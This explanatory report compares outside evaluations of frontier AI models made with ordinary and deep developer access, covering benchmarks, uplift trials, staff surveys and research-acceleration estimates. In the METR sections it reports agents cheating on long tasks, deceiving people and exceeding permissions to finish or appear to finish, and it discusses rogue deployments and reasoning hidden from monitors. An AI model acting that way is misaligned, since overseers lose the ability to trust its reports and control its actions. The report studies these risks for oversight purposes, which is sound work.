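The test of research ability used one unpublished machine-learning task whose designers knew which insights were needed to solve it. They estimated that an experienced engineer would take several days to a week to find, implement and test what Mythos Preview found. The model missed the fifth insight, partly because it tested its hypotheses poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, and partly because it ran out of time.

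The experiments in the task take a long time to run, so a short evaluation limits how many the model can try. Anthropic therefore calls the results a lower bound. A longer period of access might have let the model try more experiments, but more tokens would not have.

Mythos Preview may be better at this task than its score suggests, but the score may overstate how good the model is at research in general. Unlike much real research, the task was well defined, gave fairly quick feedback and depended little on other code or earlier research. Five insights from a single task are also too few to estimate how much better the model is than Opus 4.6.

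#### A time horizon beyond the range of the test

METR's figure has a different weakness. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it, then finding the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. If nearly all the tasks are shorter than that length, the data don't show clearly where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

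METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range, where METR gives no precise estimates but could still tell if a model was much more capable than the best public ones. Deeper access to Mythos Preview would not have made the measurements reliable, because METR needed longer tasks.

#### Two snapshots, one evaluator

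AISI's two tests come closest to a controlled comparison, since the evaluator, the simulated attack and the token limit stayed the same while the model changed. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the older one. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second attack, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

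The simulated networks behind both results had no active defenders or security monitoring, so AISI couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

#### Sorting out the argument about hacking

After the release, some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic must have exaggerated. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and concluded that the two sides had often been talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably stronger. Some early comparisons had also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

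One of the benchmarks tests whether a model can exploit 898 known flaws, but its designers estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of these could give an attacker the required control. Epoch therefore treated 65 per cent as the maximum score. Without some such correction, a model close to the real maximum would seem to have much more room to improve than it does.

Epoch found clear evidence of a big advance in exploiting known flaws, but was less sure of an advance in finding new ones. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found just one minor new flaw in curl and raised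 four false alarms.

Epoch needed no special access to reach these conclusions, because other organisations had published enough results to compare. However, it could not measure how many flaws Mythos Preview would find on the same budget as an older model. An evaluator with ordinary API access to both models could run that comparison.

#### An outside test run by Anthropic

Outsiders can also contribute without running the model themselves. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had already given 57 specialists an unpublished task that involved analysing measurements of RNA sequences, predicting how other sequences would function and designing new ones. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the task eight times, with limits of two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and sent the outputs to Dyno for grading. The model's average result beat at least three-quarters of the specialists on both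 parts of the task, but did not beat the best specialist on either.

Since the task was unpublished, the model could not have memorised the answers. Dyno controlled the grading but had to rely on Anthropic to choose the prompts, tools and limits. In this arrangement, an outside body can prevent inflated scores, but it can do little if the choice of prompts, tools and limits makes the model score below its ability.

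### One evaluator, four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.

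METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It based this on judgements about whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. The extra access helped with each judgement in a different way.

#### Means

METR tested agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents.

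An outside team could run many such tests through an API. But an ordinary customer could have tested only publicly available models, and the question was about the strongest ones inside the companies. Information about how staff used these models also gave METR evidence from real work, which benchmarks only approximate. METR also found that agents had cheated on some long tasks they appeared to have completed, which was also evidence of how they behave under pressure.

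#### Motive

METR gave little weight to tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It relied more on real incidents, including some that companies reported to it privately, and on the incentives that the companies' training methods created. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an extreme action to gain long-term power.

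The private reports matter most for that last finding. If METR had seen only public incidents, it could not have known whether there were no such cases or they just hadn't been published. The finding still depends on the companies having noticed any serious incidents and reported them to METR.

#### Opportunity

People and programs that read a model's reasoning to spot dangerous plans depend on the model having to write those plans down. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it may have to work through a long argument in writing. Some designs could remove this need by carrying more reasoning forward in the model's internal values, where nobody can read it.

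METR concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through many steps without a chain of thought. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR supported this with tests of how the models performed without written reasoning and how misleading their reasoning could be.

The raw reasoning and the unpublished facts were more useful together than separately. Without the architectural facts, METR could still have read the reasoning, but it would have had less basis for judging whether the models were doing important thinking elsewhere. With only the facts, it could not have checked what the models wrote. Even with both, it had to trust the companies' statements about training.

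#### How much the access changed the conclusion

METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This is plausible, since the limit depends on facts about internal models and safeguards that outsiders could not have obtained. However, METR makes the claim in a report to its supporters and does not say what it would have concluded from public evidence alone. The limit applied only to early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months.

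The public report is also little help for comparing the four companies, although METR asked each for the same kinds of access. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons and let the companies redact or anonymise their unpublished information.

### Why these cases don't isolate the effect of access

Shallow-access and deep-access assessments of a frontier model usually also differ in date, snapshot and method. For instance, METR's work on early-2026 models and its later "high-access" study at Anthropic addressed different questions about different models. Any difference in their conclusions could have come from the access, the questions or several months of progress.

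Looking at a single evaluator's record doesn't solve the problem. A list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks each assessment as either a partnership with the developer or done without company involvement. METR published an assessment of GPT-4.5, done in partnership with the developer, in late February 2025, and one of DeepSeek-R1, done without the company's involvement, less than a week later. The two assessments differ in model and developer as well as in company involvement.

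The labels are also a poor guide to access depth. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could inspect or fine-tune the model without the company's help. OpenAI kept GPT-4.5's weights private, but as a partner it could answer evaluators' questions.

The published cases are not a random sample. Developers largely choose who evaluates their models before release, and the companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of their information. If companies with worse results are more likely to withdraw, the published cases will make deep access look more reassuring than it is.

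Two evaluators with different access could produce a much cleaner comparison by running the same tasks on the same snapshot. A single team could also record its estimate before and after receiving deeper access, as the blue team did in AISI's sandbagging game. The extra working time might account for some of the change in its estimate, but the team could control for this by spending as long on a similar model without the deeper access.

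## Trials and surveys of how much AI helps people

An evaluator can rerun a capability test the next day if something goes wrong. An uplift study is much harder to repeat because it needs one group of people to use the model and a comparison group to work without it. Studies of misuse often also need a helpful-only model, because otherwise a finding of no uplift may only show that the filters worked.

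A capable model doesn't always help its users much, because they may ask the wrong question, miss an error in the answer, or lack the manual skill to carry out good advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

The result also depends on which tools the comparison group can use. Anthropic says it judges biological uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, which shows how much recent AI has added in total. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares how 20 novices did with the company's own open-weight model, before its launch, and with a rival's, Kimi K3, which shows what one more release would add. A model could give a lot of uplift over 2023 tools and none over its rivals. Reflection AI found no statistically significant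 difference, but a trial of 20 people could detect only a very large one.

### Software developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers thought AI had made them faster and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

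The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

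METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Task times were also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

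Suppose AI saves 5 per cent of the time on four-fifths of a developer's work and 50 per cent on the rest. Overall, it saves

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 per cent

If the developer kept the tasks that suit AI best out of the trial, METR would measure a speedup of only 5 per cent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data, puts the overall speedup in the trial at about 6 per cent. Adjusting for missing tasks and developers raised the estimate to 20 per cent, but the author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high number and did not offer 20 per cent as a best guess.

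METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone fixed tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but those who rely most on AI would be even less likely to sign up.

Lack of access caused none of these problems. METR studied tools anyone could buy and published the data so others could check its analysis. But to repeat the trial with an AI company's staff, METR would need the company's permission to take AI away from them for part of their work.

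### Staff surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence about whether its models could automate its own research. It asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's scaffold and tools. The company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on this survey because the model had already passed most of the automated tests.

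METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey:

- Sixteen people is a small sample.
- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a risk level in or out, and the key question came under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
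- Five employees gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with only those five. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed it did. METR's original review, published in May 2026, objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and dropped the objection from its updated review.

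METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Based on the risk report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

METR's access mainly helped it find the survey's flaws. A reader of the public report could not have seen the wording of the questions or known that an answer was missing. Other unpublished material also suggested that the risk was low, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company to accept that conclusion. Much of that evidence was available to anyone with an ordinary account.

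For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic did not discuss the question further with the respondents, though it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had the previous time. Even if the 18 were a random sample of technical staff, the share of all technical staff who thought the model could already do the job could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 27 per cent. Anthropic says it relied mainly on its everyday experience of using the model, which is even harder for an outsider to check.

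### Speed and value

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI. The average answer was about fourfold, though Anthropic estimates that this gain less than doubles its overall pace of research. METR (2026) suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys report how much faster they finish tasks, including tasks they would not have bothered with before.

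Suppose a researcher's main work takes five days without AI and two and a half with it. The researcher spends the saved time on extras, such as an interactive dashboard, that would have taken ten days without AI. Each day's worth of extras is a fifth as valuable as a day of the main work.

speed gain = (5 + 10) / 5 = 3

value gain = (5 + 10 × 0.2) / 5 = 1.4

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median reported speed gain was threefold, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

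METR gives reasons to doubt even the value figures. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Respondents estimated in retrospect that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3-fold, although METR's trial found a slowdown at about that time. The trial had different participants, so both results could be right.

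Surveys cost little, and METR could run this one without any AI company's help, but it can't show how much Anthropic's staff gain from models the public doesn't have. METR would like to ask employees at the major developers the same questions. It also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge the value of the work better than those doing it.

### Biology trials

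The largest independent laboratory trial comes from the research group Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. The novices spent eight weeks on tasks that together model a virology workflow. The table compares this trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and other organizations, and with Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview.

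| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 28 PhD-level biologists |
| Task | Laboratory work | Questions and problems on a computer | Writing a virology protocol |
| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | Claude Opus 4.6, or internet only |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On | Removed from Mythos Preview |
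| Who chose the models | The researchers | The researchers | Anthropic |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

#### The laboratory trial

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have made success much more than 2.6 times as likely on average.

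The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. The number of people needed in each group, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, is roughly

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that AI would raise the completion rate from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the formula gives about 72 people per group. The completion rate without AI was actually 6.6 per cent, and they would have needed about 350 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate.

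Such a trial would be expensive. One of the authors, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost of the existing one at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the team gave participants new models from the three developers it had chosen. The result is therefore an average over several models from mid-2025, all now well behind the best.

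A laboratory trial may also understate what a model could do for a more skilled user. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

#### Why the computer study found more uplift

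*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. On a multiple-choice question, a novice can submit the model's answer, so the study comes close to measuring what the model can do. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice. The two headline figures also measure different things, and a ratio doesn't show how well people did, since a fourfold gain could mean going from 5 to 20 per cent correct or from 20 to 80.

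The computer study was also less tightly controlled. Ten people did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 mostly did one programming task each. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

#### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to write a protocol, then counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. People using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. Writing a good protocol also doesn't prove that someone could carry it out.

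Participants averaged 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, which suggests that Mythos Preview is the better assistant, but the groups were small. In an earlier trial, participants using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6 failures. They had four days to finish instead of three, which may explain some of their advantage over the Opus 4.6 group. A change in conditions could therefore matter as much as a change of model.

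### What removing the safeguards changes

As with capability tests, an uplift trial with the safeguards on shows how much the product helps its users, and one with a helpful-only model shows how much the model helps people who get past the safeguards. The version Hong and colleagues used falls between the two, because switching off a classifier doesn't undo a model's own training to refuse.

Safeguards may have made little difference in the mid-2025 computer study, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Anthropic has since introduced stronger classifiers. A trial of a current product could find less uplift because the filters are better, even if the underlying model were more dangerous.

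Removing a model's safeguards also won't reveal any uplift if the model isn't able to help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts. The trial used both an ordinary and a helpful-only version of Claude 3 and found no significant uplift.

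In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview version as helpful-only but does not describe the Opus 4.6 version that way. If the Opus 4.6 version could refuse requests, refusals may account for part of the gap between 4.3 and 6.6. Anthropic also used an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, because trials with people take too long to start after the final model is ready. It chose the snapshot partly by its scores on automated tests, which Anthropic says show that the snapshot was about as capable as the final model in the areas that matter. An outside team would need access to both the snapshot and the final model to check this.

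### What outsiders can test without the developer

A team that has only API access, but enough money and volunteers, can test whether a product makes programmers faster or helps novices with biology problems on a computer. It can also run a laboratory trial of the product with its safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues' study is close to this kind of test, since participants used the models with safeguards on, through a tool connected to several developers' systems.

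Claims about a closed model without its safeguards depend on the developer. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A team with only API access could test how well the safeguards hold, but it can't run a trial of the model without them. Developers also decide whether such trials happen. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Open-weight models are the exception, because outsiders can remove the refusals themselves.

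Outsiders also need the developer's help to study a model before its release, or to measure how much it helps the developer's own staff. Even with full cooperation, an eight-week trial won't fit into the few days or weeks that companies usually leave between finishing a model and deploying it. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check how well quicker benchmarks predict uplift. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a developer could then tighten a product's safeguards. That would be too late for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

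## The speed of AI research at Anthropic, measured from inside and from outside

A researcher who works three times faster doesn't necessarily produce the next model three times sooner, because experiments still have to wait for computing power and many fail. Anthropic and METR have therefore estimated research acceleration mainly from how quickly the scores of successive models rise. In November 2026, METR published an estimate based on about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Many outsiders were estimating the same rate from public evidence, so comparing the estimates shows in some detail what deep access added.

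### Turning benchmark scores into a speed

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models reach its maximum score. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In a simple version,

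expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 0.2. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and a model five points better scores 73. But a model that is already 15 points above the benchmark scores 95 per cent, and another five points of capability take it only to 98. Small errors in the scores then become large errors in the estimate of capability.

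Anthropic maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It also includes Epoch's public data, but the two sets overlap too little to compare a model's AECI score directly with a public ECI score.

To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits one straight line up to some date and another after it, and divides the slopes:

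slope ratio = slope after the break / slope before the break

The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of AECI scores and puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. METR's main estimate is that the recent trend is 1.9 times as fast as the earlier one, which would put the earlier trend at about 15 points a year. Anthropic's models would then have improved as much in one year as they previously did in almost two.

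The ratio depends on the scale as well as the models. A rise from 100 to 110 may not be as big an advance as a rise from 110 to 120. The fit must assume a distribution of task difficulty, and a different assumption may stretch or shrink the top of the scale. If each recent point represented only three-quarters as much progress as an earlier one, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.4.

### Anthropic's estimates from April to August

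In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its trend had bent upwards. The slope ratio ranged from just under 2 to more than 4, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. So few models come after the break that moving it slightly can greatly change the line fitted to them.

Anthropic attributed the bend to particular advances by its researchers, not to AI. The researchers said the models available at the time had given them little help. Because Anthropic kept the advances secret, only the external reviewers it had briefed could judge this explanation.

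An outsider could still try to work out how much AI was helping the researchers. In July, METR (2026) did this from Anthropic's public figures on how much code its staff produced. One version of the calculation assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and put the gain in researchers' output at between 2.33 and 2.66 times. METR gave several reasons why new code might not be equivalent to old code:

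- AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function.
- Some of the code may be work that nobody would have bothered with before, worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code.
- Researchers may produce code that adds nothing to their research, for example because they enjoy making it with AI.

METR noted that internal data from Anthropic could at least partly settle these doubts. It also noted that a gain of more than 2 for researchers was compatible with Anthropic's April statement that its overall gain was "well short of" 2.

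#### One estimate, two descriptions

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. Anthropic's next report, in August, addressed the speed of research directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relays the public version's claims that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, and that AI had made internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

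METR read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR used data from this version to calculate the speedup implied by one of the company's main indicators, and got 1.97.

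The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and with its view that the estimate was probably too high. But someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant 1.97 or 1.3. Such estimates are also far too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

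The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Reading the private version therefore affected METR's view of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold more than its view of the danger.

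### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their time added up to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. A METR summary quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

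Brinsa reports that METR relied on Anthropic's records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The team had deep outside-the-box access but no black-box access to the newest models, so it couldn't rerun the benchmarks behind their scores. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

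METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of METR's estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

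The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include in the fit or its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty produced a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore can't show which of these figures is right, and a figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

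The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. If the recent trend stayed at 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 would imply an earlier trend of about 21 points a year instead of 15. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how fast Anthropic was progressing in 2024 and 2025.

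METR's overall judgement also drew on other internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can reconstruct the AECI estimate far better than the overall judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it, so even full access would not have given a simple answer.

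All these estimates concern "well-specified" tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR is unsure how closely progress on these tasks tracks progress on broader work. For example, a model may be able to run an experiment that has a clear answer, while a researcher still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

### What the unreleased models added

Outsiders usually date a model from its release. METR could use the day when most Anthropic employees got access, which also let METR date models that Anthropic never released. If the public always got models two months after employees did, the measured rate of progress would be the same with either set of dates. It would differ if the delay changed, or if Anthropic did not release some of its best models.

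The unreleased models mattered most for deciding whether progress had become steadily faster or had made a single jump. Suppose Anthropic's models had been improving by 15 points a year, and then gained 29 points in the following year. They might have improved steadily throughout that year, or they might have kept to the old rate apart from a 14-point jump halfway through, when one unusually good model arrived. Both accounts end the year at the same score, but over the last six months the steady rate would add 14.5 points, while the old rate would add only 7.5. Choosing between them therefore requires models from after the jump.

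Mowshowitz thinks someone with only the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. He says the internal models rule this out. He also says that adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated ratio to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for an Anthropic Haiku model. METR is more cautious and, according to Brinsa, found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

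A mixture of the two is still possible, because dprkay found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the jump came from something Anthropic can't easily repeat, the lasting acceleration would be closer to 1.6 than to 1.9. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. Each pair may be two snapshots of the same underlying model. If so, they add less independent evidence about the trend than the number of points suggests.

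### What outsiders inferred without access

Outsiders had disagreed about how much acceleration to expect. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had led the password-lock experiments, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who had no special access, wasn't surprised by METR's result, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. He reckons that METR's estimate puts Anthropic several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress.

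#### Public scores

A break in Anthropic's trend is visible without any internal data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog post published after METR's assessment, examined ordinary ECI scores developer by developer. The slope for the best models overall roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. This acceleration was OpenAI's, since OpenAI then had most of the leading models. Anthropic's slope didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, and its models then took the lead. The post acknowledges that the data are sparse and noisy, but the timing and size of the change agree with METR's main result.

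A single bend is only one way to describe acceleration. Epoch AI fitted seven kinds of trend to public measures of capability, including one straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with one bend, and curves that steepen in different ways. The choice of trend matters most for forecasts, because progress continues at a new constant rate after a bend but keeps getting faster on an exponential curve. A slope ratio of 1.9 describes the past year under either trend, but it is weak evidence about which will hold over the next year.

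#### Revenue

Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing.

Total revenue growth can speed up even when no company's growth does. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company starts with 90 per cent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 per cent and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Revenue also depends on prices, which competition can push well below the value of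 the work. Revenue is therefore weak evidence about the speed of research inside Anthropic.

#### Where inside and outside evidence agreed

| Question | Public evidence | What METR's access added |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic's progress speed up? | Probably, from late 2025 | Support from unreleased models |
| Was it only a one-off jump? | Public models left this open | A lasting change looked more plausible, perhaps with a jump as well |
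| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | Outsiders lacked the records to tell | METR confidently ruled this out |
| Did AI cause it? | Several explanations fitted | Probably for the most part by October 2026, on largely unpublished evidence |
| Does it extend to open-ended work? | Unsettled | Still unsettled |

### What caused the acceleration

METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026, but described this as very uncertain. Doubling the rate is an increase of 100 per cent, so AI would be responsible for 80 percentage points. On this simple accounting, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.8 times as fast as before with AI's help alone, and about 1.2 times as fast with the other factors alone.

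The share applies only to the rate at the end of the period. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. The compute records let METR rule out the most obvious alternative explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

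Anthropic staff gave METR different explanations for the speedup. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, and co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote afterwards that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. METR couldn't determine the cause by interviewing staff, because they couldn't observe how fast the company would have moved without AI either.

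AI was still mostly an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

#### A late arrival of reasoning training

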